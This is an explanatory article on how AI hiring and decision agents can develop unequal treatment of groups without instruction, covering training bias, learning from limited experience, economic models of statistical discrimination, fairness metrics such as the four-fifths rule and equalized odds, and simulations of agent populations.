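# How AI agents come to discriminate between groups without being told to

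## What discrimination by an AI agent is when nobody instructed it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions or makes decisions over several steps, often with tools and a memory, instead of only answering a question. Many agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write text from huge amounts of it. Companies can use agents to screen job applicants, assess loans or route work, and an agent doing any of these tasks may treat one group of people worse than another. Emergent discrimination occurs when an agent does this without being instructed to. It arises from what the agent has learned, from what its designers reward, or from its interactions with other agents.

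Suppose a company uses an AI agent for the first round of hiring. The agent reads each application, keeps notes on how earlier hires turned out, and chooses who gets an interview. The company's only instruction is to maximise the number of successful hires, and it does not mention sex, race or age.

The applicants still carry group labels, visible marks that sort people into groups. A label can be meaningful, like gender, or arbitrary, like membership of an invented "Team Blue". Some labels reveal protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex and age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The company can delete those labels from its application form. Proxies, other features that vary with a protected attribute, are harder to delete. A first name usually reveals sex, a graduation year reveals age, and in a segregated city a postcode reveals a good deal about race.

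Nothing in the instruction stops the agent from using any of this. If a feature helps predict who will succeed, or has seemed to help so far, using it serves the goal. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites the best-known precedent, a hiring tool that made the news in 2018 because it had learned a bias against women from historical data.

### Where the unequal treatment comes from

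A model can be biased before a company deploys it as an agent. A language model learns first from naturally occurring text and then from a smaller, curated set of material that trains it to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports small demographic effects in the hiring decisions of models that had only gone through the first stage, and far larger effects in models that had also gone through the second. The models trained in both stages favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. So "bias from training text" has to include bias from the curated text, and a company can't work out from the history of human discrimination which group its agent will disfavour.

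An average can also hide differences in how a model treats groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy et al., 2026) found minimal average discrimination against minority groups in the model it examined, but the model gave signals of productivity different weights for different demographic groups. For example, a certificate might help a man more than a woman, while a long work history might help a woman more. These effects could cancel out in the average and still decide individual cases.

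Bias can also come from the agent's own experience in use. Suppose the screening agent starts with no preference between two groups, exactly half of the applicants in each would succeed, and it first hires two people from each. There is a one in four chance that both hires from a given group fail. If the other group's record looks better, an agent that relies only on past results will then hire only from that other group, so it never collects the evidence about the first group that would correct its mistake. The agent fails to explore, which means trying options whose value is still uncertain instead of repeating what has worked.

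An agent's experience can also mislead it less accidentally, when a label really did predict something where the agent learned. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained simple game-playing agents by trial and error in a world where players had to pair up to row boats across a river. Every player was purple or teal, and in some training populations colour was correlated with rowing skill. The researchers then moved the agents to populations where colour predicted nothing. Agents from populations where colour had strongly predicted skill kept choosing partners by colour, although nobody had told them to consider it.

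The remaining origin is interaction between agents. A company may split its screening among several agents in a multi-agent system, where one finds candidates, another scores them and a third ranks the scores. The scoring agent can then treat an offhand "weak fit" from the first agent as a fact about the applicant. Agents may also sort one another into "us" and "them". Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, assigned 64 language-model agents to two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured recipients from their own group, but the effect disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

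These origins overlap. Wang, Gu and colleagues trace the favouritism in their experiment to patterns that the models had absorbed from human text, which would make training the source and the group boundary only the trigger. Distinguishing the origins is still useful because they call for different remedies, and a company can partly do so by giving the same applications to a fresh copy of the agent, with an empty memory and no other agents around it. Any unequal treatment that remains comes from the model or from its instructions and tools. Restoring the memory adds the effect of experience, and reconnecting the other agents adds the effect of interaction. These effects may not simply sum, because memory can amplify a bias that came from training.

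### Why favouring one group is enough

Discrimination doesn't require hostility. Suppose the screening agent has ten interview places left and twenty applicants with the same score, ten from each group. Tossing a coin would give each group five places on average. An agent that gives one group the benefit of the doubt might give that group seven places and the other three. The second group then gets two fewer interviews than it would on average by chance, even though the agent has marked nobody down and written nothing unkind.

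The social psychologists Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) make the same point about people in *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*. In their example, a manager rates two equally good employees who both fall between "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations". The manager knows Sylvia through their daughters' school and rounds her up. Robert, whom the manager knows less well, gets the lower rating, a smaller raise and no promotion. Hiring through acquaintances works similarly. In a segregated society, white employees who tell people they know about job openings mostly tell other white people.

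They also describe a 1971 field experiment in which researchers phoned households in Brooklyn, posing as stranded drivers who had dialled a wrong number and used their last coin. White recipients passed the message on to a mechanic for 65% of callers who sounded white and 53% of callers who sounded Black, so they discriminated simply by withholding a favour.

Greenwald and Pettigrew go much further and argue that in-group favouritism, the better treatment of those who share one's own group label, is the main mechanism of discrimination in the United States today, though they acknowledge that few studies have tested the link directly. The case of the screening agent doesn't depend on this claim. When places are limited, favouring one group leaves fewer places for everyone else, whether or not the agent has anything in common with the group it favours. A company that searches its agent's written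 output for hostile remarks may therefore find none even though the agent is discriminating.

### Tastes, statistics and neutral rules

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, the decision maker prefers one group to another. In statistical discrimination, which Arrow and Phelps modelled formally in 1972, the decision maker can't observe what matters about a person and relies on a visible feature that has tended to accompany it. For example, the screening agent can't observe whether an applicant will still be in the job in two years, so it may rely on postcode if people from certain postcodes have tended to stay.

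An AI agent can be said to have a "taste" for discrimination if a group label keeps some weight in its decisions however much relevant information it has about the individual. One way to test for this is to give the agent full information about the applicant, which should eliminate statistical discrimination but not a taste. The favouritism among Wang, Gu and colleagues' agents looks more like a taste, since the labels carried no information about anybody.

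The rowing agents are harder to classify. Their preference for a colour began as statistical discrimination, but it persisted in populations where colour was uninformative and the agents could watch how others rowed. Agents with a memory relied on colour less in the last race than in the first, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found none that reliably ignored it. Someone who saw these agents only after training might well call their behaviour taste-based discrimination. I think the distinction in a learning system depends partly on how the preference arose.

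Lawyers instead distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying the same criterion to everybody when it puts one group at a disadvantage and lacks an adequate justification. American law has a similar concept called disparate impact. If an agent marks down women because women in its records left sooner, that is direct discrimination. If it marks down anyone with a gap in employment, it will exclude more mothers than fathers, which is indirect discrimination unless the rule is adequately justified. Both examples are statistical discrimination in the economists' sense, so statistical discrimination can be either direct or indirect.

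### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Under the four-fifths rule in the US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, usually by showing that it is a valid guide to job performance. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its version of the guidelines, but the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statutory ban on disparate impact would remain.

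Selection rates leave out who was qualified. The true positive rate puts that in: it is the share of a group's qualified members whom the agent advances. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) treats equality of this rate as part of a formal criterion of fairness. Write A for the group (0 or 1), Y = 1 for "qualified" and Ŷ = 1 for "advanced". The condition is then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

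The full criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that unqualified applicants in both groups must have the same chance of being accepted.

Now let the screening agent consider 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Advanced | 40 | 28 |
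| Advanced and qualified | 36 | 27 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 2% |
| Qualified share of those advanced | 90% | 96% |

The ratio of selection rates is 28/40, or 0.70, which is below four-fifths. The gap in true positive rates is 18 percentage points. The last row shows that the people selected from group B were more often qualified than those selected from group A, as one would expect if group B were held to a higher standard.

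The company might not notice any of this, because 63 of the 68 people its agent advanced were qualified, which looks like good work. The 37 qualified people the agent turned away, 23 of them from group B, don't appear in any record of successful hires. The agent could also have served its goal better. If it had replaced the four unqualified people it advanced from group A with four qualified people it rejected from group B, 67 of the 68 would have been qualified. The selection rates would then have been 36% and 32%, a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the true positive rates would still have differed, at 72% and 62%.

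Each measure has a practical weakness. The true positive rate requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and an employer rarely finds out. Selection rates are easy to count but noisy in small samples. Even if the agent advanced both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap as large as 40 against 28 would appear about 7% of the time with 100 applicants per group. Under the eCFR guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not amount to adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants per group and selection rates of 40% and 28%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

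### When group membership is a legitimate ground

Fairness measures can conflict when base rates differ, meaning that the groups contain different shares of qualified people. If 50 of 100 applicants are qualified in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, an agent that advances exactly the qualified applicants will have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups but a selection-rate ratio of only 0.60. Unequal treatment may also be justified when group membership itself is relevant to the task.

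*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. A system that answered questions about the draft identically for both would be wrong. The paper separates questions of fact, questions of value and associations, because each needs its own interpretation and its own remedy. Hiring involves all three. US law lets employers on or near a reservation prefer Native Americans who live there, and whether that preference covers a given job is a question of fact. Whether a company should direct its recruitment at a group it has long overlooked is a question of value, which people have to settle, within the law, before an agent acts on it. A tendency for applicants from some postcode to leave early is an association. It may be accurate, but the postcode only stands in for something the company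 could ask about directly, so the case for using it is much weaker.

Telling an agent to ignore groups is therefore not a safe general remedy. Across ten models, Wang, Phan and colleagues found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire on questions where the difference between groups matters. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to recognise the relevant difference, but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to find the difference and decide what follows from it at once. Splitting the task into those two steps improved results significantly on four benchmarks. A screening agent could likewise establish whether group membership has any bearing on the job before it assesses the applicant. In the worked example it has none, since half of each group was qualified, so a relevant difference between the groups cannot justify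 the 18-point gap.

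## Theory of how neutral rules produce unequal treatment

Since the early 1970s, economists have modelled how a gap like the screening agent's 40 against 28 can arise between equally qualified groups. The decision makers in these models are mostly human employers, but they are represented as little more than rules for turning evidence into choices, so the results also apply to any software agent that follows the same rule. There are four main mechanisms. The decision maker may have worse information about one group, bring about the difference it expects, stop looking once it has found something good, or settle into a custom that gives one side more.

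### Worse information about one group

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a test, and the score s is the applicant's real quality plus some random error. If the error is usually small, the employer should take the score almost at face value. If it is often large, a very high score probably owes something to luck, and the best guess lies closer to the average for the applicant's group. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, built a model of hiring on this idea. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote its central formula in a simpler form:

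estimate = γs + (1 − γ)μ

Here μ is the average quality of the applicant's group, and γ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. This share equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error.

Suppose two groups have the same average quality, 50, and the same variance, 100. The test has an error variance of 25 for the first group and 100 for the second, so γ is 100/125 = 0.8 for the first and 100/200 = 0.5 for the second. One person from each group scores 70. The employer estimates the first person's quality at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 and the second person's at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. If the employer hires everyone with an estimate above 62, only the first person gets a job.

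Members of the first group need a score of 65 to clear that cut-off, and members of the second need 74. If quality and error both follow the normal distribution, as the formula assumes, the employer hires 9.0% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. The ratio of these rates is 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The disparity is larger for strong applicants. Someone whose real quality is 70 has an 84% chance of being hired if they belong to the first group and a 34% chance if they belong to the second.

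This depends on the cut-off being above the average. A noisy test pulls the employer's estimates for the whole group towards the average, which hurts its strong members and helps its weak ones. If the employer had plenty of jobs and hired everyone with an estimate above 38, it would hire 91% of the first group and 96% of the second. With a cut-off of 70, it would hire 1.3% and 0.2%. The survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that the better-measured group fills every job approaches one as the number of candidates per job grows. This is a concern for anyone who uses an agent to pick ten people out of a thousand.

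Phelps's paper mostly considers employers who believe that one group has a lower average quality or a wider spread, and it introduces unequal test error only late, as a variant. Its opening example is a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The rule makes sense if the traveller expects the hotel restaurant to be the worse choice at least half the time and finds it too much trouble to check. An employer who uses skin colour or sex this way is relying on a difference between the groups, real or supposed. In the calculation here, the groups do not differ in quality, only in how well the test works for them.

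A test could work less well for one group than for another. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minorities as a possible cause. A screening agent could have the same problem if it had seen few applications from a particular country, or if it relied on interview transcripts made by software that transcribed some accents poorly.

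Hiding the group label doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the employer can't see the groups and hires everyone who scores at least 65. It now hires 9.0% of the first group and 14.4% of the second, because the second group's noisier test produces more very high and very low scores. The gap in selection rates has reversed, yet an applicant with a real quality of 70 is still more likely to be hired if they belong to the first group (84% against 69%). A more accurate test for the second group would help.

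Aigner and Cain doubted that this mechanism explains much pay discrimination. If an employer hired everybody and paid them according to its estimates, both groups would earn the same on average, since the estimates average 50 in each. A gap could arise if, for example, the employer also disliked uncertainty. After the test, the remaining variance in quality is 20 for the first group and 50 for the second, so a cautious employer might pay the second group less. But Aigner and Cain thought the actual pay gaps, perhaps 10% to 30% at the same level of schooling, were too large for caution to explain. Large firms can spread the risk, less cautious employers can bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large pay penalty would give someone a reason to write a better test. Aigner and Cain found the version with a high cut-off more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market. First-round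 screening, with few places and many applicants, is much more like admissions than wage setting.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

So far the applicants' quality has been fixed. If people can train, a noisy test does further harm, because an employer that gives the score less weight gives people less reason to improve it. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which people invest in their skills in proportion to γ. With the numbers above, members of the second group would invest five-eighths as much as members of the first, so two groups that began with the same ability would come to differ in skill.

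*The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow, 1971) explains unequal treatment without assuming any difference in the test. Fang and Moro explain the model step by step. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 in a skilled job, and an employer must spend 10 per worker to find out who is skilled. If half of a group is skilled, the employer spends 20 to find each skilled worker, and competition between employers pushes the skilled wage up to 80. If only a fifth of the group is skilled, the employer spends 50 to find each one, and the wage is 50. Workers choose whether to acquire the skill, and those who face the lower wage have less reason to do so. A belief that few members of a group are skilled can therefore lead to few of them becoming skilled.

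Fang and Moro point out that unskilled workers in this version should never apply for the skilled job, because a worker who fails the check earns nothing. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, fixed this flaw and moved the discrimination from pay to job assignment. In their model, everyone in the better job earns the same, but one group may find it harder to get that job. They thought this more realistic because unequal pay for the same work flagrantly breaks the law and is fairly easy to detect.

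Their simplest example uses a test with three possible results: pass, fail and unclear. A trained worker passes 40% of the time and gets an unclear result 60% of the time. An untrained worker fails 80% of the time and gets an unclear result 20% of the time. The better job is worth $8,000 to a worker. In both groups, the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from nothing to $10,000. A trained worker in the better job earns the employer one unit of profit and an untrained one loses it three, so the employer wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained before giving them the job.

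A pass or a fail determines the employer's decision, so the employer only has to choose what to do about unclear results. Workers decide whether to train based on what they expect the employer to do.

| | Employer appoints on an unclear result | Employer rejects on an unclear result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained worker's chance of the job | 100% | 40% |
| Untrained worker's chance of the job | 20% | 0% |
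| Value of training to the worker | $6,400 | $3,200 |
| Share of the group that trains | 64% | 32% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained | 84% | 59% |
| Share of the group that gets the job | 71% | 13% |

Both columns are equilibria, meaning that nobody has a reason to act differently. In the first, 84% is above the 75% that the employer requires, so it is right to appoint people with unclear results. In the second, 59% is too low, so it is right to reject them. If the employer treats one group according to the first column and an identical group according to the second, its records will confirm its beliefs about both, even if it checks them every year.

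A group's column depends on the employer's initial beliefs. The tipping point in this example is 50%. If the employer initially believes 51% of a group is trained, it will appoint applicants with unclear results, and the trained share will rise to 64%. If it initially believes 49% is trained, the share will fall to 32%. A small initial misjudgement, or a belief that was correct for a previous generation, is enough to determine which outcome a group gets.

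The employer also earns less in the bad equilibrium, making about 13 units of profit per 100 workers (second column) compared with 42 in the good one (first column). In Coate and Loury's model, no single employer can escape the bad equilibrium by being more generous, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. They add that a single employer dealing with its own workers could escape by trying different standards, if it understood what was happening. An agent that screened for a large part of an industry might be in that position, but it could also keep the whole industry in the bad equilibrium.

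An obvious remedy is to require the employer to treat equal scores equally. Coate and Loury set it aside because an outside regulator rarely sees everything the employer saw, though this objection is weaker when a company logs its agent's inputs. The remedy can also backfire. If the two groups are the same size, 48% of all workers are trained, just below the tipping point. An employer that has to use one standard will therefore reject everyone with an unclear result, and the trained share of the favoured group will fall to 32%, the same as in the other group. If the favoured group makes up more than about 56% of workers, the employer will accept unclear results from both groups, and the other group will catch up.

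Coate and Loury were mainly interested in a different policy, a requirement to appoint both groups at the same rate. This can end the stereotype permanently or preserve it. Suppose the disfavoured group is 5% of the workforce. The cheapest way to comply is to leave the majority's standard alone and appoint some minority workers who failed the test. With these numbers, employers appoint about 44% of those who fail. Minority workers then have a good chance of getting the job without training, so only 36% of them train. In this outcome, which Coate and Loury called patronising, both groups get the job at the same rate of 71%, but employers still believe, correctly, that the minority is less trained. Once the requirement ends, employers again reject minority workers with unclear results, and the share who train falls to 32%.

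*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested the policy on people in a laboratory. The good outcome appeared easily, but the patronising one didn't. Participants invested more than the theory predicted, which the researchers attributed to a preference for certainty. The patronising outcome is just as consistent with the mathematics, which suggests that a model's equilibria shouldn't be read as forecasts.

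Some evidence suggests that people adjust to what others expect of them. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder in which male and female students divided up stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks without seeing each other. Men gave more of the masculine tasks to partners they believed were men. In the next round, women whose partners had taken them for men chose more masculine tasks for themselves. This adjustment took minutes, but in a labour market it would probably take years, because people have to learn how an employer or its agent treats their group and then change what they study.

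### Success that ends the search

Unequal treatment can also arise simply because a decision maker learns from its own choices, even if the test is no worse for one group and applicants don't react to how they are treated. The screening agent that stopped hiring from a group after two unlucky hires is an example of what Denrell and March called the hot-stove effect. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths showed that good luck can have a similar result.

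In a simple example, a greedy chooser picks between two groups whose members each succeed 90% of the time. "Greedy" means that it always picks the group with the higher estimated success rate. It starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible success rate as equally likely, so its first estimate for each group is 50%. After S successes and F failures from a group, its estimate for that group is (1 + S)/(2 + S + F). It makes its first pick at random and breaks later ties by picking the same group again.

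The estimate for the untried group stays at 50%. The chooser will therefore switch only when its estimate for the first group falls below 50%, which happens when failures outnumber successes. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. There are two ways for it to come about:

- The first person fails, with probability 0.1. Failures now outnumber successes by one, and the chooser switches.
- The first person succeeds, with probability 0.9. Successes are now ahead by one, so failures have to gain one to draw level and then one more to take the lead. Each gain has probability x, so together they have probability x².

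This gives x = 0.1 + 0.9x², which has two solutions, 1 and 1/9. But x can't be 1, because successes arrive nine times as often as failures, so their lead tends to grow without limit. So x is 1/9, and the chooser has an 8 in 9 chance of never trying the second group.

If the agent keeps choosing people from the first group, it will come to estimate that group's success rate at about 90%, while its estimate for the second stays at 50%. If it switches, the most likely reason is that the first person failed. Its estimate for the first group then stays at one in three, and it will almost certainly settle on the second group. Either way, its estimates for the two groups differ widely even though the groups are identical.

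For any success rate p above one half, the same argument gives a probability of (2p − 1)/p that the chooser never tries the second group.

| True success rate in both groups | Chance of never trying the second group |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% or below | 0% |

When success is rare, failures are certain to outnumber successes eventually, which leads the chooser to switch. If only 10% of people succeed, it switches after 1.25 attempts on average. In simulations by Bai and colleagues, the bias also shrank as success became less likely. The bias is therefore worst where most candidates would do well, as in a job that nearly any applicant could handle.

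The 50% threshold comes from the even prior. The chooser stays with the first group if that group does better than the chooser expects of a group it hasn't tried. If it expected 95% from every untried group, even a group with a 90% record would eventually fall below that, and the chooser would try both. High expectations of untried groups are therefore a partial remedy. A prior in favour of one group has the opposite effect. In the simulations, it made the agents settle on that group faster, which is one way an agent's experience can harden a bias from its training.

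An agent that explores can fall into the same trap as a greedy one. Bai and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that allows for exploration. In each round, the agent draws a random plausible success rate for every group based on what it has seen so far, then picks the group with the highest draw, so it can still choose a group it knows little about. In 50 simulated games of 40 rounds, with four groups that all succeeded 90% of the time, the agents concentrated on one group and underestimated the others. The researchers also computed the best possible strategy for a game of that length, and its choices were even more lopsided.

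This happens because the agent loses nothing by ignoring three of the groups. They are no better than the one it has found, so a correct belief about them wouldn't help it. Only the people it doesn't choose are harmed. By contrast, the employer also suffers in Coate and Loury's example, and agents in the boat races of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues get higher payoffs for judging partners by conduct rather than colour. In this case, an agent that pursued its goal more effectively would discriminate just as much.

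Bai and colleagues tested this idea on people, and researchers have since used a hiring game to test it on language models. The 2,404 participants in Bai and colleagues' two online experiments visited the fictional Toma City, home to four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they met one new person from each group and chose one to help with a small business. If that person helped, the participant earned a cent. In the main version, people from all four groups helped 90% of the time.

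In the first experiment, with 399 participants, some people chose which groups to meet, while others met each group ten times in random order. The choosers picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favoured group 5 times. Everyone then estimated how often each group would help. The choosers' estimates ranged from 86 times in 100 for the group they rated highest to 42 for the lowest, a spread of 44 points. For those who met the groups in random order, the estimates ranged from 93 to 76, a spread of 17 points. Some spread is inevitable when each person's estimates are sorted from highest to lowest, so the evidence of bias is the difference between 44 and 17. The choosers also perceived larger differences in the groups' warmth and competence.

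The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, found a smaller effect. The spread was 32 points for choosers and 22 for those who met people at random. To test whether being in control mattered, the experiment also had some participants only watch the choices and results of an earlier participant. They ended up slightly more biased than the choosers, with a spread of 35 points, which Bai and colleagues hadn't predicted. The watchers took part about eight hours later than the choosers and so weren't fully randomised, but the result suggests that a lopsided record is enough to mislead someone who had no part in creating it. A new agent that inherits an old agent's hiring log would be in much the same position as the watchers.

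In this mechanism, chance in the first few rounds decides which group is favoured, so different choosers will favour different groups. Across a thousand independent employers, these differences would roughly cancel out, and no group would do worse overall. One group would do worse overall only if the employers all used one agent with a shared memory, or if something else led them to disadvantage the same group.

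### Customs that give one side more

A shared custom can produce unequal treatment even when the rules are neutral. The modellers Axtell, Epstein and Young used a simple bargaining game to study how such a custom might form between groups, and the philosophers O'Connor and Bruner later studied what happens to minorities in similar games. In the game, two players have 100 points to divide. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they both get nothing.

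What a player should demand depends on what the other side usually demands. Suppose a share a of the people one meets demand 30, a share b demand 50, and the rest demand 70. Then:

- demanding 30 always earns 30;
- demanding 50 earns 50(a + b) on average;
- demanding 70 earns 70a on average.

If everyone demands 50, 50 is the best reply, so the custom of equal division sustains itself. In a population without labels, no other single demand sustains itself. If everyone demanded 30, anyone would gain by asking for 70, and if everyone demanded 70, they would all get nothing.

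Suppose every player also has a purple or teal badge that has no bearing on anything else, including skill or need. Purple players can demand 70 from teal players, while teal players demand 30 from purple ones. A teal player who demands 50 instead gets nothing, and a purple player who demands less gets less. This custom is as stable as equal division, and so is the reverse, in which teal players demand 70. The badge affects who gets more only because both players use it to decide who gives way.

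Ordinary learning can lead a population to unequal treatment. Suppose a purple player remembers ten meetings with teal players, in which five demanded 30, one demanded 50 and four demanded 70. Demanding 70 would have earned 35 points on average, against 30 for either alternative, so the purple player demands 70. If enough purple players reason this way, teal players start to meet demands of 70 more than 40% of the time. Demanding 50 then earns them less than 30 points on average, so their best reply becomes 30, unless 70 would earn them more. As more teal players demand 30, purple players have more reason to keep demanding 70.

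The size of a group can determine which side gives way. If 10% of a large population is teal, the rest is purple, and players meet at random, a teal player meets a purple one in nine out of ten meetings, while a purple player meets a teal one in one out of ten. The minority therefore learns about the majority nine times as fast as the majority learns about the minority.

Suppose that 60% of initial demands in both groups are for 70, 20% are for 50 and 20% are for 30. The best reply is to demand 30, which earns 30 points, compared with an average of 20 for demanding 50 and 14 for demanding 70. For simplicity, assume that players change their behaviour after ten meetings with the other group, and that those meetings reflect the group's typical behaviour. Teal players reach ten meetings after about 11 rounds and start demanding 30. Purple players, who differ only in belonging to the larger group,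 need about 100 rounds. By then, roughly nine of the ten teal players they have met demanded 30, so their best reply is to demand 70, and the unequal custom is in place.

Learning quickly can also be an advantage. If half of the players had started by demanding 30, 15% by demanding 50 and 35% by demanding 70, the best reply would have been 70. The minority would have learned this first and gained the advantage. If the best reply at the start is 50, both groups move to equal division. So a minority can lose because of its size alone, but only when the initial demands make a low demand the best reply. Gelpí and colleagues mention smaller group size as one of several conditions under which coordination on tasks with unequal rewards can leave a group worse off.

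The unequal custom wastes nothing, since 70 and 30 add up to the same total as 50 and 50. A company that let several agents bargain over work or computing time and monitored only the total output would not detect it. The favoured side would also lose from a change to equal shares, because the purple players would give up 20 points in every meeting with a teal player. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the two groups could live on separate islands, as Fang and Moro put it, and the favoured group would have no reason to object if the other caught up.

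### What a model can establish

These results prove what can happen under stated assumptions. They show that a decision maker with no preference between groups can still treat them differently, and that a lasting gap need not reflect any difference the groups started with. In Coate and Loury's model, employers correctly believe that one group is less trained, but they would be wrong to attribute this to the group's nature.

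These models don't establish how often neutral rules produce unequal treatment. The error variances of 25 and 100, the 90% success rate and the opening demands were chosen for convenience, and other values can shrink a gap or reverse it. Phelps said he did not know whether most discrimination was statistical, and added that it was "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Lang and Lehmann concluded in a later review, *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, that no existing theory could explain racial gaps in both wages and employment. Most of the models also don't predict which group will lose. As Fang and Moro note, many assume the groups start out identical, so which one ends up worse off depends on history.

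A gap in selection rates doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, since any of the four mechanisms could produce the same gap. But they respond differently to intervention. A more accurate test would narrow the gap caused by noisy scores. It would also weaken self-confirming beliefs, because employers would have fewer unclear results to interpret using a stereotype. Making the agent try people from a neglected group would correct a search that ended too early. Neither measure would change a bargaining custom in which both sides already know what to expect from each other.

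## Simulated populations of learning agents

The economists' models start from a fixed rule for making choices and work out its consequences, whereas in a simulation the agents can learn the rule themselves. The researcher gives a population of agents a task and a way of learning, lets them interact thousands or millions of times, and then examines the rules they have learned. If the agents began with no knowledge of groups, any group bias must come from the task, from whom they met or from how they learn. Researchers still build some features into every simulation by hand, and how much a result shows depends largely on what those features are.

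### Groups from simple rules

In 2006, Hammond and Axelrod published an influential early simulation in which agents inherited their behaviour and did not learn. Each agent lived on a grid and had one of four tags and two inherited settings, which determined whether it helped neighbours with the same tag and whether it helped neighbours with a different one. Helping lowered an agent's own chance of reproducing and raised the neighbour's by more. Children usually inherited their parent's tag and settings, and they were placed next to their parent. By the end of 2,000 rounds, about 75% of agents helped only their own tag, a strategy that Hammond and Axelrod called ethnocentric. Another 15% helped everybody, 8% helped nobody and 2% helped only agents with other tags. The results changed little when Hammond and Axelrod doubled or halved the size of the grid, the number of tags or the amount by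 which helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing.

In later simulations, the cooperation came from children living near their parents, not from the tags. An agent that helps its neighbours is then often helping relatives, whether or not it can see a tag. Hammond and Axelrod had also included "help only my own tag" among the strategies an agent could be born with. Their result shows that this strategy can spread once it exists.

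In *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) simulated identical agents, usually 50, without tags. Each pair had a closeness between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, which set both the chance that they would interact and the chance that each would cooperate if they did. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After mutual cooperation, the gap between the pair's closeness and 1 shrank by a factor r. After mutual defection, their closeness shrank by the same factor.

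Under this rule, one early meeting can largely determine whether two agents cooperate later. If r is 3 and two strangers both happen to cooperate, their closeness rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The chance that both cooperate next time is then 69%, and the chance that both defect is 3%. If they both happen to defect instead, their closeness falls to 0.17 and the two probabilities are reversed. They also meet less often, so they have fewer chances to start cooperating.

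Gray and colleagues added a rule for gossip. Two agents who had just cooperated compared their views of everybody else, and whichever had the weaker view of a third agent moved towards the other's view by a factor t. In every setting where both r and t were above 1, the population split into completely distinct groups that cooperated internally and defected against outsiders. Forming groups benefited the agents, who averaged zero points per game without these rules, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with gossip as well. Which agents ended up together depended on chance, and the same settings could produce one large group, several of similar size or mostly isolated agents. Making all the agents more suspicious left them isolated, and making them more trusting produced a single group.

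Miletitch and Raviv (2026), in *Emergent in-group bias*, also found favouritism without markers in simulated robot swarms. They gave each robot a memory of particular partners and made its willingness to interact with them depend on past dealings. In both cases, insiders do better than outsiders although no visible feature separates them. Comparing men with women, or red agents with blue ones, would show no favouritism unless something else had influenced who met whom at the start.

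Learning agents do not always use a label they can see. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (2020) reports that agents learning from rewards used arbitrary markers to coordinate only under limited conditions. The agents' threshold for a satisfactory payoff had to be neither too low nor too high, and the available conventions had to be equally good. When one convention had a higher payoff than another, the markers became irrelevant.

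### A colour that used to be informative

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting more or less at random, and actions that lead to reward become more likely. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained their rowing agents this way. A neural network, a program with many adjustable settings, received the pixels around the agent and chose its next move.

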